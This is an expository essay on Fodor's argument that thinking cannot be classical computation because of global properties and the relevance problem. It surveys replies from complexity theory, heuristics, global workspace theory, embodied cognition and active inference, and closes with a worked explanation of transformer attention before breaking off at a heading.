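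Fodor came close to this reply himself. He imagined calling a text "globally odd" if it contains an odd number of words. Adding "John loves Mary" makes an odd text even and an even text odd. Fodor said that the sentence contributes the same three words each time, and only the result depends on the text. He denied that simplicity works like this, arguing that a thought doesn't contribute the same degree of complexity to every theory. But the added complexity is a result, as oddness is. In the program, the form of the sentence about the wind corresponds to the three words, and the score corresponds to oddness.

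### The repaired argument

Fodor may just have chosen a poor definition of simplicity. Ludwig and Schneider consider this possibility and try to build a better argument from the surrounding pages. Just before he defines simplicity, Fodor considers a crude measure of it, the number of basic symbols in a thought. This measure applies to a single sentence or to a whole plan, and a plan's count is the sum of its sentences' counts. Adding a sentence of five symbols makes any plan five symbols longer. If all simplicity were like this, step 4 would be true.

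The repaired argument therefore replaces the definition with two assumptions. The first is that a belief affects a theory's simplicity by having a degree of simplicity of its own, of the same kind as the theory's. The second is that whenever a part and a whole have the same kind of property, the part's share is simply added to the whole's. Together, these assumptions imply that a belief has the same effect on every theory, which is false, so the classical theory would again face a problem.

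Ludwig and Schneider refute the second assumption with a geometrical example. The elements are equal squares, a system is a figure made of them, and a figure's complexity is its number of sides. Three squares arranged in an L make a figure with six sides. Adding a fourth square in the notch makes one large square, which has four sides. Adding a fifth against one side of the large square, level with the corner, makes a figure with six sides again. The fourth square removed two sides and the fifth added two, although each has four sides on its own.

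They also doubt the first assumption. A plan might be complex because it involves many separate steps, but the belief that it is windy has no steps. Even if beliefs and plans shared a measure of simplicity, some other feature of a belief might affect how simple a plan is. Similarly, a lump of matter's effect on the size of a star depends on the lump's mass as well as its size.

So the repaired version fails too, although it doesn't contradict itself. To show that a process that compares forms cannot assess simplicity, Fodor needed a clear account of simplicity, and he never gave one. Computer scientists have not shown that such a process can assess it either. The score in the toy program is a poor measure of how much a belief complicates a plan, since it treats a missing boat and a closed harbour as equally bad and takes no account of how easily the traveller could get round either. A better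 measure would need more sentences and rules, but the argument gives no reason to think it would need anything else.

### Other global properties

Simplicity was Fodor's main example, but he also mentions how central a belief is to a theory, whether it is relevant to a plan, and how disruptive it would be to abandon it. Each of these depends on a person's other beliefs. Ludwig and Schneider regard it as an empirical question whether constant features of the individual beliefs account for all of them. They think the answer is very probably yes, because similar explanations have succeeded in other sciences. Being a planet, for example, is a relational property, since a planet has to orbit something. Kepler's laws refer to planets, but physicists later explained those laws by more basic ones that do not mention planets. If global properties of beliefs made a difference that nothing about the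 beliefs and their arrangement could explain, psychology would contain a kind of basic law that scientists have not had to accept anywhere else.

Fodor could answer that minds may be the exception. But this would be a prediction about future research, and the argument was supposed to settle the matter without research. Ludwig and Schneider's conclusion is also limited, because the constant features that explain how beliefs interact need not be syntactic. The classical theory could still be false for other reasons.

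Another objection comes from Robert Wilson (2004), who argues in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* that Fodor's global effects are products of thinking and need not be features of the processes that produce them. People may be conservative about their beliefs, meaning that they don't change them without reason. This is a fact about a large body of beliefs, and it implies nothing about how any single change takes place. Someone who gives up a belief only after two observations have counted against it will be conservative on the whole without ever measuring the conservatism of a belief system. Wilson adds that even if a rational thinker ought to prefer simple theories, it doesn't follow that people do.

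He also disputes step 3, because he thinks even computation is not local in Fodor's strict sense. A symbol shaped like "A" and another shaped like "if A then B" will produce a "B" only in a system that contains the right rule, so whether a symbol's shape matters to a computation depends on the system around it. Fodor could accept this without much damage to his argument, since he would presumably hold the system's rules fixed and ask what a symbol can do under them. The objection about products and processes is more serious for him, because it applies even with the rules fixed.

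### Two versions of the computational theory

Fodor anticipated attempts to save the theory by loosening it, and he distinguished two versions. In the stricter version, E(CTM), a mental representation's role in a person's mental life depends only on its essential properties, meaning those it keeps wherever it occurs. The looser version, M(CTM), requires only that this role depend on some syntactic facts, which may include the representation's relations to other representations. In the toy case, the form of "not: there is wind tomorrow" is an essential property of the sentence. That the sentence contradicts one item on the sailing list is also a syntactic fact, but it concerns the sentence's relation to the list.

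The sailing argument challenges E(CTM) but not M(CTM), which allows a belief to play a different role in each plan. Fodor objected that M(CTM) is no longer the classical theory. Classical machines operate on the parts of a symbol and their arrangement, and nothing in the shape of a sentence indicates how many other sentences it contradicts. Pinker replied that he had claimed only that the mind is a computational system, not that it has the architecture of a Turing machine, the simple device Turing used to define computation. Neural networks, including those in language models, compute with representations that change with context.

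Ludwig and Schneider deny that they too have moved to M(CTM), although on their account the effect of a belief depends on the beliefs around it. The gram of matter affects the star together with the rest of the star's mass, but the gram's own mass doesn't depend on the rest. Likewise, the program reads the form of one sentence and then the form of another, and it never needs a sentence whose form depends on the other sentences. The program is a strictly classical machine, and it gives the two plans different scores.

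Fodor's fallback for the stricter version is to enlarge the unit of computation. The simplicity of a whole theory depends on which sentences it contains and how they fit together. These are facts about the theory itself, so a computation can operate on the whole theory as a single enormous representation. E(CTM) allows a program to find out how much a new belief complicates the sailing plan by measuring the plan's complexity without the belief, measuring it again with the belief added, and subtracting the first result from the second.

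The program, however, has to go through the entire plan each time. This is easy for a plan with three requirements. But Fodor held that any belief may bear on any other, so the unit would have to grow to include everything a person believes, and the person would have to examine all of it to settle even a small question. People settle small questions in a second or two, so they can't be examining all their beliefs each time.

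### What changed in 2008

Fodor returned to the subject in *LOT 2* (2008), a sequel to *The Language of Thought*. According to a 2009 review in *Philosophical Psychology*, the central thesis of the earlier book is intact and the differences are mostly a matter of focus. But Fodor now stated his doubts about computation more cautiously. In the main passage, quoted in Mark Wilson's review of *LOT 2*, he writes that computing processes are by definition syntactic, and hence local. It is very plausible that some thinking depends on nonlocal relations among mental representations, and so "it's very plausible that at least some mental processes aren't computations". Fodor doesn't mention a constant increment here, and he concludes only that the classical theory is probably not true of all thinking.

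Mark Wilson objects that "local" changes its meaning between the premises. His example is a routine that predicts the flight of a cannonball, which programmers may reuse to calculate the sag of a rope because the mathematics is the same. Each step is still local in the sense that it operates on the symbols in front of it, but what those symbols stand for is not local, because it depends on the larger job.

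A simpler example also shows that local steps can track a nonlocal relation. Whether 7 is the largest number in a list depends on every other number in the list. A program can find the largest by comparing two numbers at a time, keeping the larger and comparing it with the next. Each step uses only two numbers, but if the list is in no particular order, the program can't safely skip any.

This second fact is much closer to what worried Fodor in the later book, at least as Gualtiero Piccinini reads it in *Fodor's Done It Again*. According to Piccinini, Fodor thought that familiar kinds of computation work well only when they handle a few representations at a time, and become unmanageable when they have to look for properties of a large set. Fodor allowed that some new kind of computation might do better, but he didn't think anyone knew how it would work. Piccinini wished Fodor had explained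 why running many processes in parallel would not help. Georges Rey, a philosopher who knew Fodor for over forty years, also describes the problem as one of tractability in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (2018).

Ludwig and Schneider's reply does not remove this difficulty. They acknowledge that the relevance problem remains even if the globality problem goes away. Nobody has proved that the relevance problem is insoluble, but showing that each step of an exhaustive search is a legitimate computation does not solve it.

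The toy program avoids the difficulty only because a person wrote its lists beforehand and included "There is wind tomorrow" among the requirements for sailing. If the only requirement listed had been that the boat must reach Chicago by evening, the news about the wind would not have contradicted it. The program would first have had to find, among everything else in its memory, the information that sailing boats need wind. The clinic's agent is in much the same position. A very simple rule could derive from "some patients get their reminders by letter" and "the old system prints the letters" that switching off the old system will stop some patients' reminders. But the rule applies only after something other than the rule has brought those two sentences together.

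## Can a computer find what is relevant without checking everything?

Finding the relevant beliefs may be much harder than drawing a conclusion from them. Fodor's example in 2000 was a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. He wrote that all of the person's beliefs together are "vastly too large a space to have to search" to answer this or any other question. So if the mind is a computer, it must be able to find the beliefs that matter without going through them all.

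### How fast the cost grows

The size of the search depends on whether beliefs matter one at a time or in combination.

| Number of beliefs | Checks, one at a time | Checks, in pairs | Checks, in every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 1.27 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | about 1.07 × 10^301 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 5 × 10^11 | a number with 301,030 digits |

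A computer that made a billion checks a second could test a million beliefs one at a time in a thousandth of a second, and every pair of them in a little over eight minutes. Testing every combination of just 100 beliefs would take about 40 trillion years, and each further belief would double the time.

Philosophers have not always made clear which of these searches they mean. In *On Fodor's Problem*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers writes that any processor with access to all of a person's beliefs would face "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars reply in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005) that this depends entirely on what the processor does with the beliefs. They argue that a large number of items is not a combinatorial explosion. If a process compares each belief once with the question,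 doubling the number of beliefs only doubles the work.

Beliefs sometimes matter only in combination. In the clinic example, the fact that some patients get their reminders by letter is a reason to keep the old system running only if that system prints the letters. An agent could find these two facts without testing every combination, by following the terms they share. Its plan mentions the old system, one fact connects that system with letters, and the other connects letters with patients. The search becomes much harder when many beliefs support or exclude one another, because the right judgment about each then depends on the judgments about the others.

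### Judging how well beliefs fit together

The philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt gave this harder problem a precise form in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997). In their model, a thinker has a set of elements, such as beliefs, and has to accept some and reject the rest. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, for example because one explains the other. The thinker satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint links two elements that conflict, and the thinker satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division of the elements is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

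The broken window and the football on the carpet make a small example. The elements are the two observations and two rival hypotheses, that the children next door kicked the ball and that a burglar broke the window. Suppose the constraints have these weights:

- The two hypotheses conflict: 3.
- The children would explain the football: 2.
- The children would explain the window: 2.
- The burglar would explain the window: 1.

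Someone who accepts both observations, blames the children and rejects the burglar satisfies the first three constraints and scores 7. Blaming the burglar instead satisfies only the first and last constraints and scores 4. No division scores 8, because the constraints can't all be satisfied at once.

Four elements allow only 16 divisions, so a computer could try them all. With 100 elements there are 2^100 divisions, as many as there are combinations of 100 beliefs. Thagard and Verbeurgt remark that no computer, and presumably no mind, could work through them. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, which suggests that no shortcut will always avoid an exponential search.

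Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution that supports the answer "yes", as one can check a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no efficient algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly.

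Thagard and Verbeurgt's proof uses Max Cut, a problem known to be hard. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. If each point is an element and each line is a negative constraint, the best cut is also the most coherent division. An efficient method for finding the most coherent division would therefore also solve Max Cut efficiently.

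Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, is hard in a similar way. Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, trace the main results back to 1990, when Bart Selman and Hector Levesque showed that a program can efficiently find some explanation in certain restricted logical languages, but that finding one that includes a particular proposition is NP-hard. In 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues proved that finding the most plausible set of hypotheses that explains all the data, such as the diseases that explain a patient's symptoms, is NP-hard in general. They found that the problem is hard when some diseases exclude others or when one disease can cancel another's effects, and that the requirement to find the most plausible set also makes it hard. In 1995 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob placed abduction in ordinary propositional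 logic in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

According to *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable*, using a simpler language for the beliefs makes abduction efficient only if that language can't express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses. Such a language would be too limited even for the story of the broken window, which needs both.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

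NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many ordinary cases are easy. Thagard's program ECHO has evaluated explanations from the history of science and from court cases, some with more than 150 propositions. It represents each proposition by a unit in a small neural network, linked so that units raise or lower each other's activity, and it accepts the propositions whose units are active once the network settles. In the results Thagard and Verbeurgt report, every network settled in fewer than 200 rounds, and larger networks did not need more rounds. A related program, ARCS, searched descriptions of 25 Shakespeare plays for the one most like *West Side Story* and retrieved *Romeo and Juliet*. These results are encouraging, but the researchers prepared the descriptions, and ARCS had very few plays to search.

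Approximation also helps. Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted an algorithm for Max Cut that efficiently finds a division with at least 0.878 of the greatest possible weight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P equals NP. That limit depended on the unproved Unique Games Conjecture until an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in his blog post *Open No More* (2026). However, a division of a large network could satisfy 90% of the weight and still include the wrong conclusion that the burglar was to blame, so a good overall score does not guarantee a good answer to any particular question.

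In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and the philosopher Cory Wright raise a more basic objection to the use of approximation in psychology. They argue that people can't find the most coherent division in every case if they have to be efficient. Either the model is wrong about what people compute, or the situations people meet have some special property that makes the problem easy. An inexact procedure does not explain how people find the most coherent division, because on some inputs it gives a different answer. A psychologist who thinks people use such a procedure should give up the claim that they maximise coherence.

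They also note that the score stays the same if someone rejects everything they had accepted and accepts everything they had rejected. In the window example, a person could score 7 by believing in the burglar while denying that there is a broken window or a football. Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence avoids this by giving observations some acceptability of their own.

A more promising possibility is that real situations have a property that makes the problem easier. Suppose that a person has a great many beliefs but only ten pairs of them conflict. Those pairs contain at most 20 beliefs, which can be accepted or rejected in 1,048,576 ways, and a computer can try each one. The remaining constraints are all positive, so a known algorithm can efficiently find the best way to complete the division. The number of combinations to try then grows exponentially with the number of conflicts,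 not the number of beliefs. Van Rooij has since worked with Johan Kwisthout and others to identify restrictions of this kind. In 2011 they argued that saying people approximate isn't enough, because for many models of probabilistic reasoning even a good approximation is NP-hard to find unless the situations are restricted too.

These results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of short logical conditions, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many proofs of minimum running times for other algorithms assumed the hypothesis. Those proofs no longer establish their conclusions, although the conclusions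 may still be true. NP-hardness proofs don't need the assumption, and whether P equals NP remains open.

Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025) showed that algorithms can do better than exhaustive search on some hard forms of abduction, though their running time still grows very fast. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) leaves more room for such improvements, but it won't make anyone think faster. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. Programs for practical problems of this type use other methods, and Fortnow says in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat them.

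So the theorems show that, unless P equals NP, a computational mind can't find the best overall fit among its beliefs in every possible situation. They don't show that computation is too slow for everyday thought. Fodor would need evidence that people always find the best fit, and their ordinary mistakes suggest that they don't.

The theorems also leave out much of the relevance problem, because the thinker in Thagard and Verbeurgt's model starts with a complete list of constraints. The list already specifies that the football bears on the window and that the price of coffee does not. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tested whether language models could work out such constraints from propositions written in ordinary language, and the models optimised for reasoning did promisingly well. But the models were given the propositions together, so the test left out the step in which a person wondering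 about a broken window first thinks of the football.

### Looking things up

Computers can find an item in a very large store without examining every item. If a program keeps names in alphabetical order, it can compare the target name with the middle one, discard the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeat. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million names and about 30 for a billion. Shanahan and Baars observe that search engines, which hold records of billions of pages, find every page containing a given combination of words in a fraction of a second. They conclude that if finding relevant beliefs only means searching a large data structure, it presents no combinatorial problem.

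A familiar reply is that a good index would let a program instantly retrieve everything it has stored about bananas and mandolins, but wouldn't identify them as the things to look up. Someone who types words into a search engine has already chosen what to look up. The clinic's agent could find the important fact at once by searching its notes for "letters", but it would first need some reason to search for that word.

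Shanahan and Baars consider a related difficulty, which is that a relevant conclusion may follow from several stored beliefs even if nothing about those beliefs indicates that it is relevant. They set this aside because people miss many consequences of their beliefs, and because how far a thinker can pursue consequences is a separate question from how it finds anything relevant. This seems right for remote consequences, such as undiscovered theorems, but it is less convincing for the immediate ones that people usually notice, such as that a spoon in a cup will move when the cup does.

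The philosopher Andy Clark suggested in 2002 that search engines had partly overcome the need for the right words. He drew on a method the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had developed for ranking web pages. It begins with an ordinary search for the user's words, then adds pages that link to the results and pages the results link to. It gives each page two scores. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The computer recalculates both until they stop changing much.

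Following links can turn up pages that don't contain the search words. Kleinberg noted that car makers' home pages might never use the phrase "automobile manufacturers", but pages that list car makers link to them. Clark argued against Fodor that a page's authority score is a global property, because it depends on the page's place in a whole network, yet a computer can calculate it by adding up numbers link by link.

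The method works because millions of people have already judged which pages belong together and recorded their judgements as links. A mind might build up similar links through experience, so that thinking of an old office computer brings to mind past problems with such computers. This would explain much of how people find what is relevant in everyday life. It would help less with finding a connection that nobody had made before, such as the one between cedar rings and storms on the Sun.

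### Rules of thumb

Many philosophers think the mind avoids exhaustive search by using heuristics, quick rules that usually work but sometimes fail. The idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, the rationality possible for a thinker with limited time and information. Simon held that people often "satisfice", meaning they stop looking when they find an option that is good enough.

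The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have described several such rules exactly. A person can use one of them, "take the best", to judge which of two cities is larger. The person checks cues in order of reliability, such as whether each city is a capital and whether it has a major football team. They stop at the first cue that distinguishes the two cities and choose the city it favours, ignoring everything else they know about them.

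Richard Samuels argues that a process need not be encapsulated to be fast. It has to use only a little information on each occasion, but that information can differ each time, so a heuristic could in principle draw on any belief. Samuels also rejects Fodor's demand for a method that is guaranteed to find what matters, because people have no such guarantee. They may well fail in just the cases where they would need to consult too many beliefs.

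Fodor replied that a thinker has many heuristics and must choose the right one. The investor could do what Jones says, do what worked last time, or do nothing until prices settle. Choosing among these rules raises the same problem of relevance as the original decision, and so does choosing a further rule to decide among them. In 2008 Fodor made a similar objection to the sleeping dog strategy, in which a program keeps its beliefs unless the situation gives it a reason to change them. To apply the strategy, the program must first determine what counts as part of the situation.

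The regress stops if the thinker doesn't have to choose which heuristic to use. A loud bang makes people turn their heads without deciding which rule to follow, and a few features of a problem could trigger a heuristic in the same way. Such triggers will sometimes misfire, as one would expect in humans. Fodor's argument therefore doesn't show that heuristics are impossible.

It is harder to explain why the heuristics work as well as they do. Sheldon Chow, who has defended Fodor's comparison of everyday thinking with science, points out that people could limit their thinking by considering only the first three items on a shopping list, a rule that would be very fast but almost always useless. "Take the best" does better because somebody has already supplied a good list of cues for the size of cities. Chow makes the same complaint about successful computer programs, whose heuristics find useful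 information partly because programmers worked out beforehand what would be relevant to the task.

### Effort, effect and conversation

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson tried to define relevance in terms that a mind could use. In their relevance theory, information is relevant to a person if it combines with what the person already believes to produce a worthwhile change, such as a new conclusion or the loss of a false belief. Information is more relevant when it produces a bigger change and takes less effort to process. Sperber and Wilson hold that human minds tend to attend to information that they can expect to have a large effect for little effort.

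They applied this mainly to conversation. A hearer tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. Suppose someone at the clinic mentions that the old system is about to be switched off, and a colleague replies, "Mrs Hill doesn't have email". The reply seems pointless until the hearer thinks of reminders. The hearer can reasonably expect it to have a point, because speakers don't normally demand attention without a reason.

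The psychologists Dan Chiappe and André Kukla objected in 1996 that the theory assumes a solution to the frame problem. To find which beliefs would produce the greatest effect for the least effort, a thinker would apparently have to try every belief and compare the results. Sperber and Wilson answered that people need only a fallible tendency towards relevance, not a procedure that always finds the most relevant information. The mind can direct its effort by how accessible an idea is and how useful similar ideas have been, without calculating the alternatives.

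That answer avoids an exhaustive comparison, but it depends heavily on whatever makes the right ideas accessible. In conversation the speaker helps. The colleague has already chosen the fact about Mrs Hill, so the hearer only has to work out why. The theory explains less about someone thinking alone, who has no such help.

### Modules that talk to each other

Carruthers accepts much of Fodor's argument about how much computation thinking requires but draws the opposite conclusion. He reasons that because thinking has to be fast, the whole mind must consist largely of encapsulated modules, including modules for thinking about people, living things and physical objects. He distinguishes several meanings of "encapsulated". A module might accept only certain inputs, follow a procedure that learning can't change, or have access to only a limited database while it works. Only the last reliably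 limits the computation. A module with a fixed procedure would still be slow if the procedure required it to consult everything the person believes.

Carruthers has to explain how separate modules could produce thoughts that combine information from more than one of them. He proposes that language connects them. One module might supply "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another "The toy is by the blue wall". The language system can join these into "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". The person then hears this sentence in inner speech, and the mind processes it much like a sentence from someone else. All the modules receive it and can respond, and their responses can become parts of the next sentence. To account for creativity, Carruthers adds a system that generates suppositions. He also suggests that people judge explanations with principles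 they already use to interpret and assess what others say.

This shows how modules could combine information with a reasonable amount of computation. In the example, though, both sentences are about the same toy, so they clearly belong together. Carruthers says only that such cycles might sometimes produce new and useful information, and the proposal doesn't explain why they should do so as often as they seem to. Shanahan and Baars are right about the combinatorial explosion, which also weakens his case for modules. If a process can have access to a large store without examining all its combinations, speed doesn't require a mind made of sealed parts.

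### Many processes at once

Shanahan and Baars think that Dennett's story of the bomb has misled people, because his robot considers one implication after another. They propose that many specialised processes work at the same time, and that each detects for itself when it has something to contribute. The processes compete for access to a "global workspace". The winner's information goes out to all the others, which may then respond, and the cycle repeats. Baars had developed this theory to explain consciousness, with the contents of the workspace as the conscious part of the mind.

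They illustrate it with an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A central process might check whether the blot looks like a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. On the global workspace theory, a process is always checking for elephant shapes. The inkblot activates it, and the idea of an elephant enters the workspace without any process going through a list of animals.

The main test case is analogy, which Fodor considered the clearest example of thinking that can draw on anything. Shanahan and Baars examine programs that retrieve analogies from memory. One of them, MAC/FAC, first compares the present situation with every stored case by a quick, rough method, then examines the few best candidates in detail. If each stored case has its own processor, the time this takes depends on the size of the largest description and doesn't grow with the number of cases. ARCS, the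 program that found *Romeo and Juliet*, is less encouraging because, in the worst case, the work of setting up its network on an ordinary serial computer grows with the square of the number of stored cases. Shanahan and Baars favour a third program, LISA, which retrieves cases in parallel but compares their details one step at a time, much as their theory requires.

Parallel processing reduces the waiting time but not the total amount of work. The brain has around a hundred billion neurons, so it may be able to give each belief its own process, but it could not do this for every combination of even 100 beliefs. The workspace might still find combinations step by step. Suppose the workspace contains the plan to switch off the clinic's old system. A process that holds the fact about printing responds, adding the thought that the letters will stop. That thought then activates the process that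 holds the fact about the patients who rely on the letters. No process has to test the facts together, but each has to detect that its own information is relevant to the thought already in the workspace.

Whether that happens depends on how each process judges its own relevance. Shanahan and Baars suggest that a process could score itself and the highest score could win. An elephant detector's score can measure how closely a shape resembles an elephant, but it is much less obvious what a process should measure if its information is that cedars grow one ring a year. The brain-scanning evidence that Shanahan and Baars cite shows that words a person consciously sees produce activity across much more of the brain than words the person doesn't notice. This supports the claim that the brain broadcasts some information widely, but not any particular account of how it selects the right information.

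### Doing without the search

Hubert Dreyfus thought all such proposals began in the wrong place, because they require a program to choose relevant facts from a store of facts that have no significance in themselves. The program could choose them if it could identify the context, for example that it is making tea and not cleaning the cupboard. But to identify the context, it must pick out the features of the scene that indicate it, and which features do so depends on a wider context. Dreyfus argued from the 1970s onwards that this regress has no end for a machine that starts with isolated facts. In his view, people avoid it because they are always in a situation to begin with. Years of practice have changed how the kitchen looks to a skilled cook, so the kettle stands out when it is time to use it, and the cook doesn't have to infer that it matters.

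This regress has the same form as Fodor's regress of heuristics, and one could reply to it in a similar way. The regress ends if some feature of the scene can trigger the right response without a further judgement about context. Dreyfus would agree that something like this happens in skilled people, but he denies that the skill consists of stored facts and rules for selecting them. His argument therefore counts more against the tea-making robot's database than against machines in general.

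The philosopher Michael Wheeler developed this approach in his work on robots whose behaviour depends closely on their bodies and surroundings. He distinguished between finding what matters within a context and moving sensibly between contexts. One of his examples of the first was a robot that Barbara Webb built to study how a female cricket finds a singing male. The cricket's ears and connected neurons respond to the pattern of the right song and turn the animal towards it. This mechanism works only for that song, so the cricket doesn't have to reject every other sound as irrelevant.

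A mechanism like this resembles one of Fodor's modules, and he could easily accept it. Moving between contexts is closer to his problem. Wheeler hoped to explain such moves through systems whose parts continuously affect one another, so that the whole can reorganise itself as circumstances change. This describes a kind of system that might be flexible, but it doesn't yet explain why the system would reorganise itself in the right way when someone at a clinic remembers the letters.

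Some supporters of active inference, a more mathematical approach, have offered it as a solution. On this theory, a living thing has a model that predicts what it will sense. It reduces the mismatch between prediction and sensation by revising the model or by acting to change what it senses. It gives more weight to mismatches that it expects to be more reliable and informative. This weighting could determine what counts as relevant. A driver approaching a junction, for example, gives great weight to movement at the side of the road and almost none to the colour of parked cars.

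*What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that neither the newest version of this proposal nor the earlier ones explain how agents focus on relevant information. In the driver's case, the right weights would produce sensible attention, but a theory of relevance has to explain how the driver arrives at those weights in a partly new situation. The paper adds that every other framework in cognitive science has also failed to solve the problem so far. These failures don't imply that no explanation is possible.

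### Getting by on well-organised knowledge

Chow argued in 2013 that part of the problem needs no solution, because people don't solve it either. He called this part the epistemological relevance problem, which is how a thinker knows what is objectively relevant, and he separated it from the task of keeping the search manageable. Something is objectively relevant if it makes a difference to the matter in question, whether or not anyone knows that it does. How objects fall on Earth was relevant to how the planets move long before Newton discovered the connection. The only way to be sure of missing nothing relevant would be to consider everything one believes. People hardly ever do this, and even scientists, who take far more care than most, have missed relevant facts for centuries.

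Fodor took people's success in everyday life as evidence that they somehow solve the whole problem. Chow thinks it shows only that they find enough useful information to get by, and he looks to the organisation of their knowledge to explain how. His example is someone looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase of several hundred books. If the books are arranged by author, the reader can go straight to Conan Doyle. If they are arranged by subject, finding another detective novel shows that the right shelf is near. In a random pile, neither method is better than luck. A heuristic can therefore be useful and take little effort, but only if it suits the way the information is arranged.

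This is a more modest target than Fodor's, and it fits the evidence about human error better. It also makes much of the difficulty a matter of arranging information rather than searching it. A librarian put the books in order and knew what readers would look for, but nobody arranges a person's memories, and the same memory may be useful for very different purposes. Chow only sketches how a mind might manage this. He suggests a network in which each idea has connections of different strengths to many others. Activity spreads most easily along the strongest connections but could in principle reach any idea from any other. Since people form these connections by dealing with the world, he expects the connections to reflect, to some extent, which things in the world depend on which. He leaves open how experience gives the connections the right strengths.

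## How does a language model settle what bears on what?

Training a language model is one way to set the strengths of connections like those in Chow's network without anyone deciding what is relevant to what. The model predicts the next word of a text. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, to reduce the error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some of the weights are used in a mechanism called attention, where they determine how much each earlier part of a text affects the processing of the current part.

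### Attention step by step

Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), originally for translation. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage a word has the same vector everywhere, apart from an adjustment for its position. In the sentence "The clinic kept the printer because it was cheap", the vector for "it" contains nothing about printers. A component called an attention head can add that information in four steps:

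1. The head multiplies the vector for "it" by a learned table of numbers to produce a new vector, the query. It uses two other tables to produce a key and a value for "it" and for every earlier word.
2. It takes the dot product of the query and each key. That is, it multiplies their first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adds up the results. It divides the total by √d, where d is the length of the query. The result is that word's score.
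3. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. This operation, the softmax, gives every word a positive share, and the shares add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its word's share and adds the results together. The model then adds this sum to the vector for "it".

For a query q and keys k₁, k₂ and so on, the share of word i is:

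e^(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ/√d)

(Most writers call these shares "attention weights", but they are different from the weights fixed in training. The shares change with every text.)

In this invented example, each vector has four numbers, so √d is 2. The query for "it" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The table leaves out the other words of the sentence.

| Word | Key | Dot product | Score | e^score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
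| printer | (2, 1, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 |
| clinic | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.117 |
| kept | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |

The vector for "it" therefore receives mostly the value for "printer".

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. In the original transformer, each query and key had 64 numbers. If those numbers varied independently with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product of a query and a key would have a variance of 64 and a typical size of about 8, which dividing by 8 reduces to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with much larger scores, the softmax would put almost all the attention on one word and training would hardly change the model's weights.

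The original transformer had eight heads working side by side in each layer and six layers in each of its two halves. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that different heads can specialise in different relationships, such as that between a verb and its subject or a pronoun and its noun. Each layer passes its output vectors to the next. By the time the model processes "cheap", the vector for "it" can already include information about the printer, so a later layer can connect "cheap" with the printer.

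Layers also let a model follow a chain of facts. Suppose the clinic's agent is about to switch off the old system. One layer may add the fact that the system prints letters to the vector for this plan. This changes the plan's query in the next layer, which may then match the key of the sentence about patients who get their reminders by letter. The process closely resembles the chain of responses that Shanahan and Baars hoped for in their global workspace, except that learned tables determine which items respond.

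Ordinary attention is less suited to some combinations of facts. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes a lookup, such as finding the town nearest to a starting point, from a join, such as checking whether two roads connect the start to a goal. For the lookup, an attention head can score each town separately. For the join, a town in the middle matters only if one road leads to it from the start and another leads from it to the goal. A standard transformer can answer only if the vector for each town already contains the necessary facts about its roads. Mohsenvand built a layer that instead keeps a vector for every pair of items. It answered questions about who was whose ancestor without error among 1,000 statements, while a small language model without the layer fell to 44%. But the layer's computation grows with the cube of the number of items, which would be far too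 much for an agent's whole context window.

### One relevant fact among many

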